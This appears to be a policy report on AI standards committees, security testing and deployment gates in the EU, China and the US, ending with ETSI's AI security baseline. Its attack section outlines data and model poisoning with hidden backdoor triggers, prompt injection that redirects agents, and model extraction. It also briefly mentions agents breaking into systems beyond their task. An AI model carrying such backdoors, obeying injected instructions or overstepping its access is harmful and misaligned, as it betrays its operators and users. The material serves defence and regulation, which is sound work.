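# Standards bodies, mandatory security testing and deployment gates for AI systems

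## What standards, security tests and deployment gates are

Technical standards, security tests and deployment gates are tools for controlling the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) systems before and after they reach the public. A technical standard is a document, written by a committee of experts, that sets out what a product must do or how its maker must work. A security test checks how well a particular system withstands attack or misuse, or how much harm the system itself could cause. A deployment gate bars anyone from releasing, selling or using a system until it meets a stated condition.

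In the simplest case, standards, security tests and deployment gates work in sequence. A committee writes a requirement, a tester checks a system against it and reports the result, and someone with the authority to decide uses the report to release the system or hold it back. Often some of these steps are missing. A developer can test for a danger that no committee has written about, and an agency can publish a result that no decision depends on.

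Car safety is a familiar example of this chain. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes how the US road safety regulator crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. The cars sold to the public are practically the same as the car tested. A large AI model is less stable, because it can give different answers to the same question and its developer can change it after the test.

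### Standards, laws, guidelines and company policies

This report uses "standard" in the sense defined in an annex to the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a World Trade Organization treaty in force since 1995. A standard is a document, approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use" and with which compliance is not mandatory. If compliance is mandatory, the document is a "technical regulation". The term "conformity assessment procedures" covers every way of checking whether a product fulfils the relevant requirements, from sampling and inspection to registration and approval.

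According to the treaty's explanatory notes, standards are defined as voluntary only for the purposes of the treaty. The international guide from which the drafters took their vocabulary also allows mandatory standards, and China publishes both mandatory and recommended national standards. The drafters also left out services, which the guide covers. This omission fits AI poorly, since most people use large models over the internet without receiving a physical product.

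Committees write standards, usually by consensus, and nobody has to follow one until a law, regulator, contract or auditor requires it. Laws come from legislatures and ministries, and courts or regulators can punish those who break them. A law often sets a general requirement and leaves the technical detail to a standard. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging, but covers this in only a few lines. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has asked the European standards organisations for a logging standard, which must give enough detail for engineers to build the feature and testers to check it. The request covers ten areas in all, including cybersecurity and robustness.

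Guidelines are looser than standards: an agency or association publishes them as advice, on its own authority, and can do so quickly. A standards body that has accepted the trade treaty's code of good practice must normally give outsiders at least 60 days to comment on a draft, and must take the comments into account. An EU code of practice is more like a standard than guidelines are. The Commission has endorsed one for general-purpose AI models, and companies may follow it or find another way to comply. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must presume that a product built to a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements, unless they can show otherwise. The Commission reserves this presumption for harmonised standards, so the code does not provide it.

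A company's own policy is the least like law. Several developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have published frameworks that promise to test for certain dangers and to add protections when a model crosses a set threshold. Each company writes its own promises, judges whether it has kept them, and can change them. Governments sometimes rely on such promises. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. ABC News reported that, as of 8 November, his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

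### Who writes standards and who runs tests

The names of the bodies are hard to tell apart, and some of them mislead.

| Body | What it is | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | The AI subcommittee of the two main world standards organisations, ISO and IEC | Standards committee |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | The joint AI committee of two European standards organisations, which drafts standards for the EU's AI Act | Standards committee |
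| ETSI | The European Telecommunications Standards Institute, the third recognised European standards organisation | Standards organisation with its own committees |
| TC260 | China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, which also covers generative AI | State-run standards committee |
| BSI | The British Standards Institution, the UK's national standards body | Standards organisation with its own committees |
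| NIST | The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce | Government laboratory |
| CAISI, now CAISSI | The centre within NIST that evaluates AI models | Government testing unit |

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is Subcommittee 42 of the first Joint Technical Committee (for information technology) of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO is a non-governmental organisation with members from more than 170 countries, according to *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 1*, a page from the standards distributor iTeh Standards. The subcommittee dates from 2017, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 records its first meeting in April 2018. ISO lists the American National Standards Institute as its secretariat. Companies do not vote in the subcommittee, where the rule is "one country one vote", according to its chair, Diab,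 in *AI Overview*. JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC established in June 2021, also takes in its experts through national standards bodies.

Two abbreviations each refer to more than one body. ISO has its own TC 260, which deals with human resource management and is unrelated to the Chinese committee. BSI is also the abbreviation for Germany's federal cybersecurity agency.

Despite its name, NIST is not a standards committee. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page last changed on 30 September 2026, lists research, testing and evaluation, and the development of guidelines and standards. On AI, "development" mostly means doing preparatory work for other organisations. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes a task group, in a consortium that NIST runs with outside organisations, that will write "zero drafts" of standards on AI testing and then submit them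 to a standards process led by the private sector.

The testing centre, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. The order, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, gives the new term the US Code's existing definition of artificial intelligence. A "super intelligence" guideline from NIST is therefore an AI guideline, and the term doesn't imply that the systems it covers are smarter than people.

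CAISI works by agreement with developers. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that in May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with those three companies to evaluate models before release and assess them afterwards. It also evaluates models from developers that have signed no agreement, such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 for anyone to download. The GLM-5.2 evaluation measured the model but was not a deployment gate, because no American agency could have made the release depend on it.

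A laboratory of this kind runs the test and reports the results, but leaves the decision to someone else. In the United States that separation has weakened. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report on 12 October 2026 that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been "asked to informally report" to a White House office. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, so outsiders cannot check decisions against the tests. Critics fear that findings could be softened to suit the industry. Others expect the move to bring prominence and perhaps money to a unit with $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

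### Three meanings of security

"Security" in AI documents can refer to three different problems.

The oldest is protecting the model and its owner from attackers. Attackers may copy the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They may also slip poisoned examples into the training data or hide instructions in a web page that the model will later read. Most of this work extends ordinary computer security, and the tester acts as an intruder.

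The next problem is misuse by the model's own users, such as a customer with a valid account who asks for help with a poison or malicious software. The defences are refusals, filters and account monitoring. To test them, the tester plays the customer and rewords the request until the model complies or the tester gives up. Specialists call both exercises red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm.

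The last is limiting the harm the model itself can do to others. Developers now release many models as agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent may break into a computer it was never told to access. To find out how much damage is possible, testers measure the model's capabilities, sometimes with the safeguards switched off, and watch what the system does when left to work on its own.

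Passing one of these is little evidence of passing the others. A company can guard its weights perfectly and still sell a model that explains nerve agents to anyone who asks. The tasks listed by NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* reflect part of this division. They include writing guidelines for improving the security of AI systems and evaluating capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Another task, searching foreign systems for backdoors, falls into both categories because an attacker plants a hidden trigger that then makes the model itself do harm.

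"Security testing" covers all of this, so readers of any result need to ask what the testers measured. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (October 2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISSI. Scale wanted to measure how much "uplift" a model gives, meaning help beyond what the user already knows, and to find where safeguards are lacking. By the company's own figures, the roughly 30 frontier models it tested were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. A higher score would turn a middling tool for chemistry students into a better one, but it would be bad news for someone worried about weapons. Separately, Scale found that in most scenarios the models answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous.

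### Dual-use

The term "dual-use", now also applied to chatbots, comes from export-control law, where it refers to goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation expressly includes items that can help to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A product need not be a weapon to be dual-use, but its exporter may need a licence, depending on the item, the destination and the buyer.

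The system depends on exporters being able to tell whether their product is on the list. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives two American examples, encryption bit length and the performance of computing hardware. Officials published those thresholds so that companies could work out their obligations, but kept their assessment methods classified.

The term "dual-use" has become broader when applied to AI. FedScoop defines it as technology that people could use "for good or bad", which would include ordinary tools. A more useful definition keeps the link to serious harm by limiting the term to AI whose legitimate capabilities can also materially help cyberattacks, weapons development or military operations. The word "materially" excludes a model that only repeats what a library book contains. Even under this definition, harmful uses are hard to separate from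 legitimate ones by subject. Scale's research lead gives the example of a question about how to synthesise a protein, where the same process could produce a good material or a bad one.

Export controls on hardware can rely on listed specifications such as a processor's speed, but a model also has no specification sheet that shows how useful it would be to an attacker. Lawmakers have therefore often used the amount of computation that went into training, counted in floating-point operations, which are a computer's basic arithmetic steps. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. The earlier American threshold was ten times higher, at 10^26, and came with a legal definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in a 2023 executive order that has since been revoked.

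De Mooy calls such a figure "a screen, not a definition of risk" because developers can arrange training to stay under it, better algorithms get more out of the same computation, and cheap further training can change what a model does without exceeding it. She is right about all three, but capability tests also have a drawback. They measure danger more directly, but they require a trained model, and by then the developer has already paid for the training. De Mooy wants developers to know before a training run ends whether they will face a review, so she keeps the figure as a first filter and adds capability tests after it.

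### Four forms of control

The state can act on a report in four ways, which differ most clearly in what happens if the authority does nothing.

Under **approval**, an authority must agree before release. For example, a company submits its trial results to a regulator and may not sell a new drug until the regulator approves it. If the regulator does nothing, the drug stays off the market.

Under **self-declaration**, the maker certifies its own product. A toy manufacturer selling in the EU checks the toy against the safety requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. If it has followed harmonised standards that cover all the requirements, no outside body has to check the toy before it goes on sale. The manufacturer doesn't have to wait for the authorities to act, so an unsafe toy with its paperwork in order stays on sale until an inspector examines it.

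A **review window** gives an authority time to examine a system before its release. In the United States, for example, companies planning a large merger must notify the competition authorities and then wait, usually for 30 days. The authorities can ask for more information, which extends the wait, or go to court to block the deal. If they do neither, the merger may go ahead.

A **stop order** lets an authority halt a release or withdraw a product already in use. Recalls are a common example. American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet national standards, but the regulator that runs the crash tests can order a recall if a defect turns up later. Cars are therefore subject to both self-declaration and stop orders, and most regulated products are subject to some mix of this kind.

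A deployment gate, in the strict sense, is a condition that must be met before a system can be released. Required approval is always a gate. Self-declaration is a gate if the law forbids sale without the declaration, and a review window is a gate if the developer has to wait before release. An order to withdraw a product is not a gate because it comes after release, but it can be more drastic. In the summer of 2026, the US government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and De Mooy writes that customers had no warning.

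Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, provides for developers to give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release. Participation is voluntary, so the review is not legally a deployment gate. De Mooy finds no definition of when the review period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when the period ends. She proposes that the model should then be released unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons. Merger review, which has a window of the same length, already gives companies roughly that protection.

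## How a committee's standard is written and becomes binding

Most of the controls just described need a written requirement to test against. The first standard produced for the EU's AI Act is EN 18286, which covers how AI providers should manage the quality of their work. It took legal effect almost three and a half years after the European Commission requested it.

### A European standard from request to citation

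A harmonised standard begins with a standardisation request, a formal decision in which the Commission lists the legal requirements it wants covered and sets a deadline. The Commission issued its first AI request in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act was published. CEN and CENELEC accepted it but missed its April 2025 deadline. A new request in 2025 gave them until August 2026, according to the committee secretariat's slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025).

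Working groups of experts write the text. EN 18286 came from JTC 21's Working Group 2, whose convenor comes from Small Business Standards, an association that represents small firms. European Commission officials attend the meetings without a vote. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission counted seven such officials, five from the unit that supervises the Act. They explain the law to the experts and point out problems early, but they don't draft the text.

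The group could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. The Commission found that its aim and its concept of risk were too far from the Act's. The standard is mainly about risks to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Once a draft is mature, it goes to public enquiry. National standards bodies collect comments from anyone and then vote on the draft. The enquiry on prEN 18286 (the "pr" marks a draft) opened on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. Normally the experts then work through the comments, and the national bodies vote again on the final text.

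In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC made that second vote optional for the AI Act standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a draft with a positive enquiry vote can go straight to publication, and JTC 21 deals with the comments in the next version. The boards also asked for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The ordinary working groups would see those drafts only "for information and final comments" before the enquiry. Both measures are exceptional and temporary, and the boards wanted the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A real mistake found during the enquiry may therefore stay in the standard until it is revised, while companies build their systems to the uncorrected text.

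EN 18286 seems not to have needed the shortcut. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the vote on formal approval closed on 11 June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* also dates the approval to June, but Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced on 30 July that the standard had been published.

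Publication alone gives a standard no legal effect under the AI Act. The Commission must first check it against the Act and the request. For AI standards, the Commission decided to use its own staff instead of outside consultants, with a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. The criteria include wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, tests that other people can reproduce, and requirements that apply to the product and not to its maker's competence or resources. The last criterion is an odd fit for a standard on how a company manages itself.

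The Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026. The European Parliament or a member state can still object that the standard falls short of the law, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The standard that matters most for security, the draft prEN 18282 on cybersecurity for AI systems, is further behind. CEN and CENELEC put it out to enquiry in 2026. If the result is positive, the October 2025 decision allows them to publish it without a second vote.

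### How TC260 and NIST write theirs

TC260 is closer to the state. The Standardization Administration of China supervises it and approves its national standards, and a state institute runs its secretariat. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guides its work, so the agency that will later judge companies also helps decide which standards TC260 writes.

Companies still do much of the drafting, together with universities and state laboratories. After the Standardization Administration accepts a proposal, a drafting group writes the text and TC260 publishes it for comment. Under national rules in force since March 2023, the comment period is normally at least 60 days. The committee's members then vote. If at least two thirds of the votes cast are in favour and no more than a quarter are against, the text goes back to the Standardization Administration for approval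 and publication.

TC260 can also issue technical documents on its own authority, which is much quicker than producing a full national standard. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023, and by the end of February 2024 TC260 had issued TC260-003, a set of basic security requirements that companies could use for those services. The full national standard that replaced it, GB/T 45654-2025, appeared in April 2025 and took effect that November.

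NIST does not hold a vote. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress ordered it to write a risk management framework for AI. NIST asked for information in July 2021, then published a concept paper and two drafts and held public workshops. Anyone could object, and NIST received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. NIST's staff decided what to change, and the agency released version 1.0 in January 2023.

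That makes NIST fast and open, but also dependent on whoever runs the government. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. A president can't order such a change at JTC 21, where national standards bodies would have to vote for it.

### Routes to legal force

#### China: GB and GB/T

China's Standardization Law, as revised in 2017, makes some national standards mandatory, and these carry the prefix GB. Article 10 reserves them for matters such as health, safety and national security, and Article 25 forbids anyone to make, sell, import or provide a product or service that does not meet them. GB 45438-2025, a mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content, has been in force since September 2025.

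GB/T 45654 is a recommended standard (the "T" stands for *tuijian*, "recommended"), so a company can depart from it without breaking the Standardization Law. However, Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment from any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and the internet regulator uses TC260's requirements as the criteria for that assessment. A company that wants to launch a public chatbot therefore has little choice but to follow the recommended standard. Article 27 of the Standardization Law also requires a company's products to meet any standard it has publicly said it applies.

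#### The EU: presumption of conformity and common specifications

Article 40 of the AI Act gives providers that follow a harmonised standard a legal advantage called the presumption of conformity. A provider may instead ignore the standard and assemble its own evidence. That can be expensive and uncertain for a small firm, so a voluntary standard can in practice work much like a rule.

The presumption applies only to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", according to a recital in the European Commission's 2025 request. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that EN 18286 gives a presumption for Article 17, on quality management. A provider that follows EN 18286 fully still has no presumption that its model withstands an attack, because Article 15 covers that.

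As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards organisations refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, including one that neglects fundamental rights. The Commission can do this only if no suitable standard has been published in the Official Journal and none is expected within a reasonable time. Common specifications bring the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but a provider that does not follow them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

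The Commission has been reluctant to use this power. It wrote in its February 2026 reply, when the standards were already late, that it was "not planning to develop common specifications" and preferred to fill gaps with guidance. It would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review. Guidance is quicker to produce, but it carries no presumption of conformity, so a provider that relies on it has weaker protection in a dispute.

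#### The United States: agencies, contracts and safe harbours

No general federal law gives NIST's AI documents comparable force over private developers. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act does, however, require federal agencies to apply NIST's security standards to their own systems. Since August 2025, NIST has been adapting its security controls for AI systems, and the same law could require agencies to apply those versions.

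Procurement can also make a standard binding on companies. Defence contractors that handle certain sensitive information must follow NIST's Special Publication 800-171, a catalogue of otherwise voluntary security requirements. In November 2025 the Pentagon began phasing in a certification scheme for those requirements, and some contracts require an outside assessor to check compliance. A contractor that falsely claims to comply can be sued under the False Claims Act. European public buyers can also write a standard into a tender, though EU procurement law requires them to accept equivalent solutions. Private customers also ask suppliers for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A supplier that fails the audit loses its certificate and may lose the customer, but it isn't fined.

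Several American states have instead tried rewarding companies that follow a standard with legal protection, known as a safe harbour. Ohio set a pattern in 2018 with a law that gives businesses a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework such as NIST's. Under a Texas AI law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can escape liability if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement to the agency's AI risk framework, or with another recognised framework. As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI Act offered a similar defence to companies that found and cured a violation and followed NIST's AI risk framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The legislature later postponed the act.

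The NIST framework that these laws refer to is a list of desirable outcomes for organisations of every kind. It sets no threshold for compliance, so a court has little basis for judging a company's claim that it "substantially" complied. The Texas law also refers to the most recent version of the profile, so if the federal government orders NIST to rewrite it, the conditions of the Texan defence change without a vote by the state legislature.

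### One control in three places

Testing for poisoned training data illustrates how much these routes matter. An attacker who can slip examples into a training set may teach the model to misbehave, perhaps only when a particular phrase appears. A developer can guard against this by checking where its data came from, searching for suspicious clusters of examples and probing the trained model for hidden triggers.

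Suppose a company trains a language model on web pages, does none of this, and offers the model to the public as a chatbot and to employers as a tool for screening job applicants.

In China, the company's legal risk comes from the chatbot. TC260's standard on the security of training data, GB/T 45652-2025, is only recommended, so nobody can fine the company merely for departing from it. The regulator would have to connect the departure to a binding duty, such as the duty in Article 7 of the Interim Measures to take effective steps to improve the quality of training data. Under Article 21, the penalties would then come from the cybersecurity and data laws. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, the regulator can warn the company, order it to correct the fault and, if it refuses, suspend the service. The regulator can also act earlier and more simply by finding the security assessment inadequate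 and holding up the launch.

In the EU, the company's legal exposure comes from the screening tool, because the Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use. Article 15 requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The tool's provider is responsible for these measures, and Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. These duties will apply to recruitment tools only from 2 December 2027, so as of early December 2026 no authority can impose that fine. Once they apply, a company that skipped the tests in a cited cybersecurity standard could still defend itself by showing that its other measures were good enough.

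In the United States, a NIST report on attacks against machine learning, AI 100-2, describes poisoning and the defences against it in detail, but private companies don't have to follow the report. A company becomes liable mainly if it has promised to do security testing. A customer can sue for breach of contract, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers about its security. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. Texas's AI law punishes intentional misuse, so a careless omission would probably not violate it.

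| | Technical document | Who could be penalised in early December 2026 | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | GB/T 45652-2025, recommended | The provider of the public service | Interim Measures, cybersecurity and data laws |
| EU | prEN 18282, draft | Nobody yet under the high-risk rules; the tool's provider from December 2027 | AI Act, Articles 15 and 99 |
| United States | NIST AI 100-2, guidance | A company that promised the test and skipped it | Contract, consumer protection law, California's frontier AI law |

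Of the three companies, only the Chinese one might have to satisfy an official about its data before launch. The European duty is the most explicit and will carry the heaviest fine in the table, but it is a year away.

### Who sits on the committees

If a standard can determine what counts as obeying the law, it matters who writes it. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman about JTC 21. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September, according to *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025).

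Its central charge is that a few large companies dominate the work. By Corporate Europe Observatory's own count, published in January 2025, companies and consultancies made up 55% of JTC 21's 143 members. The Commission has no official figures, but it cites a questionnaire launched by the committee's inclusiveness group in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

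Both counts could be roughly right, because they date from different times and a questionnaire covers only the people who answer it. A self-employed consultant whose clients are technology companies might well choose the category "Independents". Without published affiliations, outsiders can't check. Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, because a company can pay someone to attend every meeting for three years, which a small charity usually can't afford.

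The Commission argues that industry should be central to writing standards, because turning a legal requirement into a specification takes people who have built such systems, and because companies are the main users of the result. This argument has considerable merit. A test for data poisoning written by people who have never cleaned a training set would probably be either trivial or impossible to carry out, and the Commission's checklist requires tests that others can repeat.

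Other interests are also represented. Besides the small-business association that convenes Working Group 2, the European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group, and ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. The EU helps pay for this. On average, ANEC receives €1.37 million a year in operating grants and the trade unions receive €366,000, though these sums cover standards work in all fields. The Commission concedes that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process. ECOS, the environmental group, mostly follows the AI work without taking an active part.

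The complaint about fundamental rights is harder to answer by adding members. A standard on data quality may have to specify how much worse a recruitment tool can perform for one group of applicants than for another. An engineer can measure the difference, but how much is acceptable is a political judgement, made here by experts whom voters cannot remove.

The Commission replies that it checks the result, and its record gives this some support. When about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure of the standards and the way they fitted together. The Commission also found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, although it would have been convenient to use an international text that companies already followed. But in the same reply, the Commission accepts that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard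 that follows the right procedure and matches the law. Where the law requires only an "appropriate" level of something, several very different thresholds could match it, and the committee chooses among them.

Secrecy makes the choice harder to follow. In certain circumstances, CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent. Their online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert. The Commission says it doesn't hold the affiliations. It argues that the public has no overriding right to see drafts and minutes because they are not part of EU law, and that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

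In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the EU's Court of Justice treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in access to such standards. But European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pointed out in an April 2026 letter, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she asked the Commission to secure more openness from the standards organisations, though she cannot force it to comply.

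The critics have the better case on this point. Copyright and sales are a reason to withhold a draft text, but hardly a reason to keep the public from knowing which company an expert works for. The forewords of Chinese recommended standards list the organisations and individuals who drafted them, and NIST published online the comments it received on its AI framework. Neither practice seems to have discouraged practitioners from taking part.

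### Paywalls and missed deadlines

Many European standards cost money, even when a law gives them effect. DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells the bilingual draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. The price won't matter to a large developer, but it may matter to a small company that needs the whole set of AI Act standards, or to a researcher who only wants to know what the rules are.

Standards bodies defend charging for standards because sales help pay for their work. Without that income, governments or the participating companies would have to cover the cost, and more money from companies would worsen the problem of their influence. However, NIST publishes its documents for free, and ETSI publishes its standards for free, including EN 304 223 on AI security. Chinese law requires free publication of mandatory standards and encourages it for recommended ones. In the EU, under the *Public.Resource.Org*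 judgment, the Commission must disclose a harmonised standard on request once it has cited the standard, as it now has with EN 18286. Before citation, the old restrictions remain, although some national bodies let people read a draft online for free while it is open for comment.

The deadlines have done more damage. In September 2025 the JTC 21 secretariat blamed the complexity of the subject, the time consensus takes, and an influx of experts who had never written a standard for the delays. The last reason complicates the case for wider participation, since critics want more newcomers from outside industry. EN 18286 took about half as long from request to publication as the average European standard, which The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) puts at six years. The original two-year timetable was unrealistic for a field with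 few agreed tests.

Legislators postponed the high-risk duties, which Parliament and the member states had already agreed, partly because the committee's standards were late. A recital to the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, 2026), the amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, lists the delayed standards among the reasons why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. Companies that dislike these duties benefit from such delays whether or not they cause them, but there is no public evidence that anyone in JTC 21 stalled on purpose.

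Legislators have tried to prevent another delay. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the new dates will apply whether or not the standards are ready. On 6 October 2026 the Commission also proposed a general reform of standard-setting. It would cut the average time for developing a standard to four years, clarify when the Commission may fall back on common specifications, and let companies use interim results to support a claim of conformity. Parliament and the member states must still agree to the proposal. If the cybersecurity standard is late again, providers will have to show compliance with Article 15 in December 2027 using their own evidence, unless the Commission has written common specifications by then.

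## What AI security standards require

The European cybersecurity standard is still a draft, but providers can use other advice. ETSI has published a full standard, ISO and IEC have published guidance, and NIST is writing a set of controls. These documents cover much the same attacks but rarely specify how well a defence has to work.

### The attacks

ETSI and the UK government refer readers to NIST AI 100-2, a report on attacks against machine learning. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks partly by what the attacker can control, such as the training data, the model's parameters or the documents a system reads while running.

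In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters training examples. This can make the whole model worse, cause errors on a few chosen inputs, or plant a hidden trigger, known as a backdoor. Developers of large models are exposed because they collect text from across the web. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The attacker may need to poison only a fairly small share of the data.

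In model poisoning, an attacker changes the model itself, and may then publish it for other companies to build on. Researchers have found that backdoors in such models can survive both further training by the new owner and safety training, so a company can't count on its own training to remove a backdoor from a model it has downloaded.

Attacks with adversarial inputs, which NIST calls evasion, change the model's input rather than the model itself. Slight alterations to an image have led vision systems to misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign and made self-driving cars swerve into the oncoming lane.

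In a prompt injection attack on a language model, the attacker writes instructions that override the developer's, either typing them in directly or hiding them in a web page, document or e-mail that the system will read later (indirect prompt injection). The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. SQL injection has exploited a similar flaw in databases for decades. A successful prompt injection may let the attacker extract private data or make an agent carry out the attacker's task instead of its owner's.

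The last group of attacks is theft. An attacker who sends many queries and studies the answers may be able to work out details of the model's weights or design (model extraction), find out whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference), or recover some of the data itself. Limits on queries help, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that a determined attacker with enough resources can get round them. Breaking into a server and copying the weights is an ordinary computer intrusion, which their report leaves to conventional cybersecurity.

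Different documents define these classes differently. In the draft European standard, data poisoning includes tampering with data that a system looks up while running. In the NIST scheme, planting instructions in that data would be indirect prompt injection. A supplier that claims to have tested for poisoning should therefore say which definition it used.

NIST's taxonomy also covers users who try to get round a model's safeguards, but the standards mostly leave this kind of misuse out.

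### ETSI's baseline, stage by stage

The most complete of these documents began as a voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, which the UK government published in January 2025 and took to ETSI as the basis for an international standard. ETSI issued it as a technical specification that April and adopted a revised version as a European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The catalogue of the Estonian standards body, EVS (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation for EN 304 223, so complying with the standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

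ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) assigns most duties to three roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians control access to the data and look after its integrity. One company can hold all three roles. The standard has 13 principles, divided into 72 provisions. Of these, 49 contain a "shall", which marks a requirement for anyone who claims to follow the standard, and 23 contain only a "should", which marks a recommendation.

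| Stage | Principle | Mainly responsible | Provisions with "shall" | Provisions with only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Awareness of threats | All three roles | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Security in the design | Developers, operators | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Threats and risks | Developers, operators | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Human responsibility | Developers, operators | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Assets | All three roles | 6 | 1 |
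| Development | 6. Infrastructure | Developers, operators | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Supply chain | All three roles | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Documentation | Developers | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Testing | Developers, operators | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communication with users | Operators, with information from developers | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Updates | Developers, operators | 2 | 2 |
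| Maintenance | 12. Monitoring | Developers, operators | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Disposal | Developers, operators | 2 | 0 |

At the design stage, a company must write down the problem the system is meant to solve and the system's security risks before deciding to build it. The company must train its staff, check outside components for AI-specific risks, and design the system to withstand attacks and unexpected inputs. Human oversight is required only where the company relies on it to reduce a risk, in which case the company must build and maintain technical measures to support it. Otherwise, oversight is a recommendation.

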